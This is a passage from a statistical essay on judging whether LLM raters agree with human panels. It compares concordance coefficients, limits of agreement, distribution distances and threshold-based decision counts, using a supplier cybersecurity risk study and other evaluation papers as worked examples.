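Like r, the CCC and the ICC depend on how much the items in the sample differ. The lung meters are a clear case. Calculated from the published readings, their CCC is 0.94, the same as r, because the participants' lungs differed so much that errors of 80 litres a minute looked small in comparison. Leaving out the software inventory, which lowers r in the supplier study, lowers the other coefficients too:

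| Measure | All 18 scenarios | Without the software inventory |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Consistency ICC | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| CCC | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Limits of agreement | −2.7 to −0.6 | −2.7 to −0.6 |

The CCC falls by more than half, and only the limits stay the same.

Li and colleagues' results on the 0–5 scale contain a similar puzzle. They also report the average absolute gap between people and models as a share of the scale:

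| Benchmark | Absolute-agreement ICC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of sentences | 0.91 | 10.2% |
| Moral choices | 0.89 | 9.5% |
| Toxicity | 0.86 | 13.0% |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 10.0% |
| Truthfulness | 0.57 | 15.7% |
| Open-ended answers | 0.52 | 8.5% |

The models' scores were closest to people's on open-ended answers, where the ICC was lowest. Li and colleagues explain that the average gap can be small even if a judge's scores do not reflect the differences between items.

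The low ICCs for safety in the mental health study may have the same cause. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance, which leaves little variation on which to base any coefficient. Badawi and colleagues suggest instead that the judges lack the necessary expertise, but the judges' offsets were relatively small on safety, and their squared errors were the lowest of all seven qualities.

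Researchers can also raise a coefficient through their choice of sample. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* acknowledges that deliberately widening the range of scores raised its agreement figures. The 300 texts selected for human rating came from low, middle and high bands of the judges' scores.

Defenders of the ICC can reply that this dependence is partly intended, because a one-point disagreement matters more among suppliers whose ratings differ by two points than among suppliers spread over the whole scale. This reply holds if the sample resembles the cases the model will rate in practice, but a measure in points, such as the limits of agreement, is safer for comparing studies with different samples.

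### One number for two kinds of error

An absolute-agreement ICC or a CCC of 0.5 may come from a large offset with little scatter, or from large scatter with no offset. For example, in *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, three models scored the quality of published studies, and their ICCs with human raters were similar, at 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5's average score was 0.14 points below the human average, while Gemini's was 0.93 points above it.

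The CCC can even rank judges in the wrong order for a user who cares about distance from the panel. These are the five models in the supplier study:

| Model | r | CCC | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.23 | −3.6 to −0.3 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 0.82 | 0.54 | −1.8 to 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.16 | −2.5 to −0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.71 | 0.14 | −3.5 to −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.63 | 0.14 | −3.2 to −0.6 |

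Unlike r, the CCC correctly ranks ChatGPT first. But it ranks Gemini above Llama, although Llama has a smaller offset and less than half the scatter. The mean squared difference from the panel is 3.16 for Llama and 4.30 for Gemini. Gemini does better on the CCC because its ratings are more spread out, which raises their covariance with the panel's.

Badawi and colleagues address this by reporting several numbers. A high consistency ICC with a low absolute-agreement ICC indicates that a judge orders items well but rates them at the wrong level, and the signed offset shows whether its ratings are too high or too low. They argue that researchers who relied on squared error alone would discard such a judge. The limits of agreement separate offset from scatter more simply, because their midpoint is the offset and their width depends only on the scatter.

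### Who decides what is close enough

The limits do not determine whether a model is good enough. Bland and Altman considered this a question of judgment, and one to settle in advance if possible. They suggested that a difference of 10 litres a minute would not affect a patient's treatment, but that a difference of 100 probably would.

Without such a decision, researchers can call almost any result acceptable. In their study of conference abstracts, Liu and colleagues reported limits of agreement for ChatGPT of −0.99 and 1.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. They described this as reasonable overall concordance, although the limits span more than half the length of the scale.

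Some researchers judge a model's agreement with humans against how much humans disagree with each other, as others do when setting equivalence margins. *The Assessment of Body Image Based on Large Language Model* compared two models' limits of agreement with those of human raters and classed both models as consistent on all four dimensions. On the behaviour dimension, DeepSeek's limits were −0.51 and 2.29, and the human limits were −1.17 and 2.83. DeepSeek counted as consistent despite an average offset of 0.89 because the human limits were wider.

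The models in the supplier study would pass the same test, even though they rated all 18 scenarios lower than the panel did. If two professionals rate a scenario independently, each with a standard deviation of 2.44, their difference has a standard deviation of about 3.45 and limits of roughly −6.8 and 6.8. The limits for the difference between the models' average and one professional's rating are −6.6 and 3.2, which fall inside that range. Human disagreement is a reasonable standard for judging scatter, but it does not justify accepting an offset, because two professionals chosen at random are equally likely to differ in either direction.

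A company can instead start from the size of error it could tolerate. If it required ratings to be within one point of the panel's, the models' average would be close enough in two of the 18 scenarios, awareness training and third-party suppliers.

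## The view that the whole spread of scores should be compared

An LLM judge that gives nearly every case a 5, or never gives the top rating, can have a mean offset close to zero if its errors at the two ends of the scale cancel out. To detect these patterns, some researchers compare how often the model and the human raters use each score, without matching their ratings case by case.

### Equal averages from different scores

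The simplest tool is a histogram, a bar chart of how often each score occurs. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate workers who had typed text from hard-to-read images. For each worker, the model saw the result on one page of ten, along with the average and spread for all workers. One version of the five-point scale had only general labels, such as "Meets Expectations" for a 3. For the other, they told the model to give a 5 to the best 20% of workers, a 4 to the next 20%, and so on.

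| Score | General labels | With target | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 22.3% | 20% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 17.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 15.8% | 20% |
| 4 | 17.7% | 22.3% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 22.3% | 20% |
| Mean | 3.02 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| Standard deviation | 0.92 | 1.48 | 1.41 |

The means are practically the same, but with general labels more than half of the workers got a 3. The standard deviation and the quantiles both reflect this bunching. The 25th and 75th percentiles are both 3 with general labels, compared with 2 and 4 with the target.

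Two common measures reduce the comparison to one number. Both start from the cumulative share F(k), the share of ratings at score k or lower. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative shares at any score. The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps at all scores, which on a five-point scale means

W = |F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + |F₁(2) − F₂(2)| + |F₁(3) − F₂(3)| + |F₁(4) − F₂(4)|

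The gap at 5 is always zero, because every rating is 5 or lower.

| Score or lower | Target | General labels | Gap | With target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7.7% | 12.3 | 22.3% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 40% | 20.0% | 20.0 | 39.6% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 60% | 76.5% | 16.5 | 55.4% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 94.2% | 14.2 | 77.7% | 2.3 |
| Sum of gaps | | | 63.0 | | 9.6 |

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the ratings would have to move to turn one histogram into the other. Its value from the target is 0.63 points with general labels and 0.10 with the target. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances are 0.20 and 0.05, but these are shares rather than points, so they don't reflect how far apart the scores are. *ThreadBench* (2026), which checks whether simulated online discussions resemble real ones, uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to decide whether two distributions differ and the Wasserstein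 distance to describe by how much.

Two samples of human ratings would also differ somewhat by chance. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) therefore uses a separate group of people as a baseline, so that readers can compare the model's distance from the human ratings with the distance between two human groups.

### The histograms of the supplier study

Pinto and colleagues drew histograms of the ratings in their supplier study and concluded that people mostly gave scores from 3 to 5 and the models from 1 to 3. These are the counts for the 18 scenarios, with the models' ratings averaged:

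| Average rating | Panel | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.9 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 to 2.9 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 to 3.9 | 14 | 2 |
| 4 to 4.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 to 5.9 | 1 | 0 |

Fifteen of the models' 18 averages are below the panel's lowest, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 15/18 ≈ 0.83.

For two lists of equal length, the Wasserstein distance can be calculated by sorting each list, pairing the ratings by rank, and averaging the absolute differences. Here it is 1.66 points, exactly the size of the mean offset, because every rating in the models' sorted list is below its counterpart in the panel's. Adding 1.66 to each of the models' ratings reduces the distance to 0.30. The remaining distance is mostly due to a difference in shape. Before the adjustment, the gap averages about 1.9 points over the 13 lowest pairs and 1.1 over the five highest.

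The Wasserstein distance adds more information when comparing ChatGPT with the less experienced professionals, where a t-test found no significant offset. The mean offset is −0.20, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.56 because ChatGPT's ratings vary more across the scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.97 compared with 0.42 for the group's average ratings.

However, neither that comparison nor the histograms are quite fair, because the human scores are averages over many people, and averaging shrinks the spread. In the full panel, the scenario averages have a standard deviation of about 0.6, while individual ratings of the same scenario have a standard deviation of 2.44. All the individual ratings together therefore have a standard deviation of about √(0.6² + 2.44²) ≈ 2.5, four times that of the averages in the histogram. About 94% of the variance in individual ratings comes from people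 disagreeing about the same scenario, which the histogram leaves out.

The histogram shows the group's averages, so it is misleading as a picture of what individual professionals answered. Pinto and colleagues themselves write that the senior professionals gave very few ratings below 3. That is true of the averages, only one of which is below 3, but the individual ratings had a mean of 3.87 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. If their distribution was roughly bell-shaped, more than a quarter of them were 2 or lower.

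Whether the models use too little of the scale depends on which human spread they are compared with. Across the scenarios, the five models' standard deviations run from 0.67 for Llama to 1.31 for Gemini. All five exceed the 0.62 for the panel's averages, so the models don't look compressed by that comparison. They all look severely compressed next to the pooled individual ratings, which have a standard deviation of 2.5. Neither human figure shows how one professional uses the scale. Each person's 18 ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 if people differed only in general severity, and about 2.5 if they differed only in their views of particular scenarios. The published averages are compatible with anything in between, so only the individual answers could show how much one person's ratings vary.

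Averaging can distort a histogram in other ways too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports an example from 258 essays by English learners. Two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, and the researchers averaged the two scores and rounded halves up. Nearly half of the averages fell halfway between two levels, so rounding moved many of them up. Of the raters' individual scores, 25.4% were a 4 or 5, compared with 36.3% of the rounded averages.

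### Leniency, severity and compression

A judge that rarely gives high scores may be avoiding both ends of the scale or may simply be strict, and checking how often it gives low scores helps to tell which. The three LLM judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study gave a 4 or 5 at most 4.2% of the time, while the human raters did so 25.4% of the time, even by the fairer figure. But the judges did not avoid the bottom of the scale, so they were mainly strict. Human raters gave a 1 in only 11 of 3,096 scores, whereas the judges gave it between 30 and 376 times in about half as many scores. Adding one level to every score raised the judges' exact agreement with the human labels from between 14% and 30% to between 47% and 60%. The two human raters agreed exactly about 51% of the time. The judges also separated weak essays from strong ones less than the raters did, which adding a level cannot correct.

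*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) shows compression at both ends more clearly. Doctors screen for cognitive impairment by asking patients to draw a clock, which a clinician scores from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). In the study, several models rated about 100 drawings at each score. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, slightly better than the best image classifier trained for the task. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings that humans had scored 5, and it gave a 1 to nearly 60% of those they had scored 0. Neither the mean offset nor agreement within one point would reveal this pattern.

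Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. Showing GPT-5 five examples of each score raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. Removing medical wording, which they suspected made the model cautious, made the ratings worse.

Raters are often lenient when nobody has defined good performance. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies. With general labels, it gave 61% of them a 3, 37% a 4, and hardly anyone less than a 3. Earlier studies of company records found that managers rate their staff in much the same way. Telling the model to put 20% of the executives at each score made its ratings more varied, but mostly at the top, so they also became more lenient. The average rose from 3.41 to 3.57, further from the target of 3, while the Wasserstein distance from an even split fell from 0.78 to 0.70. A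 researcher who reported only one of these measures could conclude that the instruction had helped or that it had done harm, depending on which they chose.

The instruction worked better on job applications. Rilke and Sliwka had the model write the applications at five levels of quality, so there were real differences to find. GPT-5-mini was again lenient with general labels, but when it was given the target and rated five applications at a time, it assigned each score to about 20% of the applications.

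People's leniency can depend on the consequences of a rating. In the typing task, human raters gave scores out of 100 that were 9.7 points higher when they knew the score determined the worker's bonus. The same information did not change the model's ratings.

Models can be more lenient or stricter than human raters. Four of the five judges in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) were more lenient than human experts, but in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 11 of the 12 judges scored Brazilian exam essays more strictly than humans did. Grok 4.3's small average offset in the Arabic study was misleading. It scored answers only 2 percentage points too high on average, the least of the four lenient judges, but its scores were the most widely spread of all five and differed from the experts' by 13 points on average, the largest error in the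 study.

### When compression is an artefact

Researchers often look for compression by grouping items by their human score and averaging the model's scores in each group, but this can make the model look compressed when it isn't. If the ratings follow a straight line with some scatter, the model's group averages rise by r × sₘ / sₕ for each point on the human scale. With equal spreads and r = 0.5, they rise by half a point. If the items are grouped by the model's score instead, the human averages rise by r × sₕ / sₘ for each point on the model's scale, which is also half a point. Each rater therefore seems compressed relative to the other, even though their spreads are equal. This is regression to the mean, caused by the same chance errors that tilt a plot of the differences against the human ratings.

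The judges' scores in Sunkavalli's study at first seemed strongly compressed. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. To check this, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays that two people had scored independently. He grouped the essays by the first person's score and compared the judges' scores with the second person's, so that errors by the first person could not create the pattern. The compression remained in two sets, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth.

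The same caution applies to a study in which people seemed to use a narrower range of scores than the model. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score from 1 to 5 how unfairly chatbots' answers differed when, for instance, a man or a woman asked the same question. The 47 people whose ratings they kept gave higher scores than the model where it had scored low, and somewhat lower scores where it had scored high. Staab and colleagues attribute this partly to people reading short summaries while the model read the full answers. But they also grouped the answers by the model's score, which would bring the human averages closer together even if people used the scale as fully as the model did, so the result is weak evidence that people avoid extreme scores.

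### Identical histograms, different ratings

The main objection to comparing distributions is that it discards the information about which rating belongs to which item. Suppose a panel and two models rate four suppliers:

| Supplier | Panel | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Q | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| R | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| S | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The panel and both models each gave the scores 2, 4, 6 and 8 once. Their means, standard deviations and histograms are therefore identical, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distances between them are zero. Yet both models disagree with the panel on every supplier. Model A is always two points off but roughly follows the panel's order (r = 0.6), while Model B reverses it (r = −1).

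The Wasserstein distance always lies between two measures from earlier sections:

size of the mean offset ≤ Wasserstein distance ≤ average absolute difference per item

The second inequality holds because pairing the ratings in sorted order gives the smallest possible average difference, so the real pairs cannot be closer on average. The raters therefore disagree about individual items by at least the Wasserstein distance on average, but they may disagree by more, so a small distance does not prove that they agree. For ChatGPT and the less experienced professionals, the three values are 0.20, 0.56 and 0.69.

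A matching distribution is enough for some purposes. A company that only wants to know how common severe cases are would get the right answer even from model B, as long as later cases resemble the sample. But the company could not use model B to decide which supplier to investigate.

The target scale for job applications had a similar limitation. It brought the histogram of ratings closer to the intended one but hardly changed the average distance between an application's rating and its intended quality. Having the model rate five applications together reduced that distance by about 0.2 points, probably because the model could compare them with one another.

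## Whether the human ratings are the right standard

The five models rated cybersecurity risk lower than the professionals did. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate the risk, but their data can't establish this. The supplier in the 18 scenarios is imaginary, so it has no record of breaches, and nothing in the study could show that 3.6 was a more accurate average rating for it than 1.9. The models may have missed weaknesses that experienced people recognise, or the professionals may have been too suspicious of a supplier whose answers were mostly reassuring.

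### Error or difference

Calling the gap a model bias assumes that the panel is right. That assumption looks doubtful in some fields where researchers have checked expert judgment against outcomes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* cites research in which doctors relying on unaided judgment often underestimated heart risk, particularly in high-risk patients. A model with the same tendency would have an offset near zero against a panel of such doctors, so it would appear unbiased in a validation study.

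The opposing view is that an organisation answers to expert judgment even when nobody can prove it accurate. If a supplier leaks customer data, the company has to explain why it granted access, and it can point to what competent analysts would have done. A risk rating also reflects how much risk the company will accept, which isn't a fact about the supplier. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar position, that LLM judges should reflect human judgment because they are meant to work in place of human evaluators. Pinto and colleagues want final decisions to stay with qualified professionals.

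Both views can be right about the same gap. An offset of −1.66 is a good reason not to replace analysts with these models while leaving everything else unchanged, even if the models' ratings were closer to the truth. But a company that uses its experts as the standard still has to specify which experts, because some may give higher ratings on average than others.

### How far apart the people are

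The paired t-test that showed a significant offset between models and people also shows one between two groups of people in the supplier study. The 32 senior professionals gave an average rating of 3.87, while their 18 less experienced colleagues averaged 3.12. The senior group's average was higher in 16 of the 18 scenarios. Across the scenarios, the differences have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.55, so the standard error is 0.55 / √18 ≈ 0.13, t is 5.8 and the 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 1.02.

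Pinto and colleagues infer that experienced professionals tend to rate risk higher. The t-test doesn't establish this, because it doesn't generalise to other professionals. Individual ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 2.41. If all of that spread came from some people rating consistently higher than others, the difference between the group means would have a standard error of 2.41 × √(1/32 + 1/18) ≈ 0.71, and a gap of 0.75 could easily be due to who happened to volunteer. If people's ratings instead varied independently from one scenario to the next, the standard error would be only about 0.17. The published averages don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

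The panel's mean rating depends on who is in it. The panel had 32 senior professionals and 18 others. If those numbers were swapped and the group averages stayed the same, the panel mean would be 3.39, and the models' offset would shrink from −1.66 to −1.45 with no change in the models' ratings. ChatGPT's offset from the full panel, −0.68, is smaller than the gap between the two groups, while the other four models' offsets are more than twice that gap. All five models average below both groups, so using one group or the other as the standard would change the size of the offset but not its direction.

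The same thing happens with single annotators. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), which studies psychologically informed refusals by language models, an LLM judge scored the psychological grounding of replies 0.56 points higher than one annotator and 0.94 points higher than the other. If both annotators rated the same 50 replies, their average scores differed by 0.38 points. *PsychoSafe* suggests that the annotators judged replies against psychological theory in general, while the LLM judge assessed whether a reply was reasonable given the little the user had written. Part of the offset would then come from different interpretations of the criterion.

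Jafari and colleagues found much larger differences among experts. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, using a shared rubric with eight factors. Their intraclass correlations were between 0.09 and 0.30, and some psychiatrists rated consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a shared standard matters most, and least about ADHD. In interviews, one put safety first, another valued keeping the person engaged, and the third gave weight to culture. A sample of three is too small to show how common such disagreement is, but the study does show that trained psychiatrists using the same rubric can still differ in how high they rate. Adding more raters with the same conflicting approaches would make the average more stable but wouldn't resolve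 the disagreement.

### Using human differences as a baseline

Many studies therefore test whether a model differs from people more than people differ from one another. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the kappa between the judge and the experts' combined labels was 0.77 on one score, within the range of 0.62 to 0.88 for pairs of experts. The paper cites this as support for using the judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with one annotator at a time. A paired t-test checks whether the model does better than that person, after an allowance for its lower cost, and the model may replace people if it passes this test against at least half of them. Neither comparison shows whether the model tends to rate higher or lower than people do.

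In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) measured the direction of disagreements between raters as well as their size. They studied chatbots' replies to people in a mental health crisis, such as someone with suicidal thoughts. Two experts and several candidate judges scored a sample of replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), and the researchers counted how often each rater scored higher or lower than another.

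| Rater | Compared with | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | 33.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Expert 1 | 27.2% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Expert 2 | 19.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Expert 1 | 37.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Expert 2 | 31.6% | 10.4% |

GPT-4o mini looks lenient compared with one expert and strict compared with the other. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it has no systematic bias and chose it as their judge. However, its scores differed from an expert's by 0.65 points on average, more than the average difference of 0.46 between the two experts.

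However, the figures for direction can't all be right. If GPT-4o mini scored a reply lower than Expert 2 did, then either it also scored the reply lower than Expert 1 did, or Expert 1 scored the reply lower than Expert 2 did. By the table, these cases cover at most 16.0% + 6.8% = 22.8% of the replies, but the published figure for GPT-4o mini scoring lower than Expert 2 is 25.4%. The paper may have swapped the two experts when comparing them with each other, because the figures are consistent if Expert 2 was the more generous one. GPT-4o mini would then be between the two experts in generosity.

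Llama 4 Scout is a clearer case because, compared with either expert, it scored replies higher far more often than lower. It exceeds one expert's scores about as often as the other expert does, so that comparison alone could make its leniency look like normal human variation. Comparing it with both experts rules that out, at least for this small panel. Similarly, the five models in the supplier study have lower averages than both professional groups.

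### Separating clear cases from disputed ones

People also disagree more about some cases than others. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Correlation* that a single agreement figure for a whole data set hides this variation. In one of their data sets, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers sorted about 10,000 sentence pairs by how many people chose the same answer, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

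| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | α among people | α between Claude 3 Sonnet and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all pairs, Claude seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with one another, but only because of the disputed pairs. On the pairs that people found clear, Claude agrees with them much less than they agree with one another. Even a random labeller can look good on disputed items, because when two people disagree, a third label matches one of them or neither, so it can't do worse than they did. Elangovan and colleagues add that in fields such as medicine, a model that departs from a firm human consensus may have serious deficiencies.

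The human figure of 1.00 in this table is true by construction, because the row contains only pairs on which all five people agreed. A sixth person would presumably have disagreed with some of those answers as well. Selecting disputed pairs likewise lowers the human figure.

He and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer when they reanalyzed three sets of ratings of software and its documentation. They held out one human rater at a time and measured how well that person agreed with the median of the others. Against this baseline, the best model judges from the original studies did worse than people overall. GPT-4-turbo had seemed better than people at judging the content of disputed code summaries, but a human rater put in its place showed the same apparent advantage. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently outperform the original judges.

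These studies measure agreement, but sorting scenarios in the same way can also help examine an offset. In the six supplier scenarios where the professionals' ratings varied least, the models' average was 1.49 points below the panel's. In the six where they varied most, it was 1.78 points below. The gap therefore doesn't come only from disputed scenarios. However, even the least disputed scenario had a standard deviation of 2.06 points, so the panel wasn't close to a firm consensus on any of the 18.

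### When the average is nobody's rating

Suppose ten analysts rate a supplier where one administrator controls every system. Five consider this normal for a small firm and give a 2. The other five see a serious weakness and give an 8. The average is 5, a rating that no analyst gave.

| Model's rating | Offset from the average | Analysts within one point | Average distance from an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
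| 2 | −3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | +3 | 5 | 3 |

If five of ten analysts rate a risk 2 and the other five rate it 8, their mean rating is 5. Compared with that mean, a model that gives a 2 appears to underestimate the risk by three points, although it agrees exactly with half the panel, while a model that gives a 5 has no offset despite agreeing with nobody. The median doesn't help much, because averaging the two middle ratings also gives 5, and an eleventh analyst would move it to 2 or 8, depending on which side that person took.

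Jafari and colleagues call averages of this kind "arithmetic compromises", and the published supplier data can't rule them out. Two groups of equal size that rated a scenario 1.2 and 6.0 on average, with little variation within each group, would produce a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 2.4, close to the overall figures for the real panel. Many other patterns would produce the same figures, so a validation study should publish the individual ratings to show which pattern it found.

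One person may also consider several ratings correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can produce an offset even when two raters agree on which ratings are correct. If an analyst and a model would both mark any rating from 3 to 5 as correct, but the analyst always gives 5 and the model always gives 3, the offset is −2.

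Their remedy is to ask raters for every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set. This information can't be recovered later from single answers. If 70% of raters call a comment "not toxic", all of them might think that is the only correct answer, or nearly half of them might also have accepted "toxic". With response sets, the judge's users can decide how to handle such cases. For example, a content moderator might remove every comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading.

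The way ratings are collected can change which model looks like the best judge. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second to last when the comparison used single answers. When it used response sets, which include every answer a rater would accept, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. But the researchers collected response sets only from the models. For the people, they had to assume how often someone who gave one answer would also have accepted another, and they tried a range of assumptions. The 30% therefore shows how large the effect could be but doesn't establish its usual size.

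Asking for response sets takes more of the raters' time. The researchers found that about 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to correct most of the error in choosing a judge. They also recommend making the question more precise where possible, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it. For a risk scale, a company could ask each analyst for the lowest and highest rating they would defend, and count how often the model's rating falls outside that range.

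### What would settle the level

Observed outcomes would be the most direct evidence. A company could follow its suppliers and count breaches, but it would also have to define what the points on its scale mean. Breach counts can show that suppliers rated 4 fail more often than suppliers rated 2, but not that a particular supplier deserved a 4, unless a 4 stands for some frequency. Suppose each point meant a 1% chance of a breach within a year. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 4% from one of 2%, the company would need to follow roughly 500 similar suppliers for a year. Even then, if a high rating leads the company to make a supplier repair a weakness, the repair may prevent a breach and make the rating look mistaken.

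Adjudicated cases are quicker to obtain. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, three senior cardiologists set the reference answers for the 30 cases. They classified the cases independently, then settled their three disagreements by discussion. Eight other clinicians had weighted kappas with these answers ranging from 0.15 to 0.93, so a study that used only one of those eight as its standard could have reached very different conclusions about a model depending on which one it chose.

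Ten of the 11 language models in that study underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. "Underestimated" is easier to justify here than in the supplier study, because European guidelines prescribe a formula, SCORE2, for a patient's ten-year risk of a first cardiovascular event. The researchers applied the formula themselves to the blood pressures, cholesterol levels and other values that the models had extracted from each case. In the 20 cases where SCORE2 applies, this raised the models' weighted kappas from 0.15–0.61 to 0.85–0.90. The models had mostly read the cases correctly and then made mistakes in calculating the risk or assigning the class, and the guidelines give a right answer for both steps.

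The paper acknowledges that its standard is still partly subjective, and that it is stricter than everyday practice because the cardiologists were concentrating on calculating rigorously. Adjudication also works best when the experts share a rule they can appeal to. The three psychiatrists had no such rule, so discussion might only have shown which of them was the most persuasive.

Describing what each point on the scale means can help when there is no formula or outcome to check ratings against. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues wrote a description of every score for every type of crisis. For suicidal thoughts, a reply gets a 1 if it encourages suicide or gives details of methods, and a 3 if it shows care but omits key safety steps such as a crisis line. The two experts who rated the replies still gave different scores to 40% of them, though their scores were within one point of each other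 on 95%. The study didn't test ratings made without the descriptions, so it can't show how much the descriptions helped.

For suppliers, the descriptions could state the consequence of each rating. A 3 might mean access without conditions, a 6 access only after repairs, and a 9 refusal. Analysts who disagreed about a rating would then disagree about what the company should do, which its managers can decide. Pinto and colleagues labelled only the ends of their scale, as low and high risk, so part of the 1.66-point difference may arise because the numbers in between meant different things in the models' ratings than in the professionals'.

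## Whether the gap changes decisions

A company can find out whether the gap matters to it by counting the decisions that would change if it used the model's ratings instead of its analysts'. It doesn't need to know who is right about a supplier to do this. For example, if it acts only on ratings of 8 or more, and neither the analysts nor the model rates any supplier above 6, even an offset of 1.66 points changes no decisions.

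### A threshold of 3.5 on the 18 scenarios

Suppose the company follows up every answer rated 3.5 or higher. Pinto and colleagues set no threshold, so this one is only an illustration, but it splits the panel's ratings evenly. These are the nine answers that the panel would flag:

| Scenario | Panel | Models' average | Do the models flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Software inventory | 5.5 | 4.26 | Yes |
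| 7. Vulnerability management | 4.5 | 2.58 | No |
| 15. Suppliers and third parties | 4.0 | 3.14 | No |
| 11. Data recovery | 3.8 | 2.48 | No |
| 14. Awareness training | 3.8 | 3.52 | Yes |
| 1. Hardware inventory | 3.7 | 1.18 | No |
| 4. Secure configuration | 3.7 | 1.28 | No |
| 9. Browsers and email | 3.6 | 1.46 | No |
| 10. Antimalware | 3.5 | 1.30 | No |

The models' average flags two of the nine answers and none of the other nine, despite its correlation of 0.81 with the panel. One of the seven it misses is vulnerability management, which the panel rated second highest.

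The individual models differ more in their flags than in their correlations. ChatGPT and Llama have almost the same correlation with the panel (0.82 and 0.80), but ChatGPT flags five of the nine answers and Llama only one. Gemini has the highest correlation and flags two. DeepSeek and Claude flag only the awareness training and miss the software inventory, which the panel considered the riskiest answer.

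At the same threshold, the senior professionals' average ratings flag 13 answers and the less experienced professionals' flag two, although the two groups are only 0.75 points apart on average. A company that relied on its less experienced staff would follow up as few answers as one that relied on the models, but the only answer on both lists would be the one about the software inventory.

### How many cases lie near the threshold

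If a model rates every case c points lower than people do, it misses exactly the cases that people rate at or above the threshold T but below T + c. With a constant gap of 1.66 points and a threshold of 3.5, it would miss cases that people rate from 3.5 up to 5.16, which include eight of the panel's nine flagged answers. The models miss only seven of these because their gap on awareness training is unusually small.

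The damage therefore depends on where the threshold is:

| Threshold | Panel flags | Models flag | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| 3.0 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| 3.5 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 4.0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The offset is −1.66 in every row, but the number of changed decisions ranges from 0 to 14. Even a small offset can change decisions if many cases lie just above the threshold. A constant offset of 0.3 points would remove four of the panel's nine flags at a threshold of 3.5, but none at a threshold of 5.

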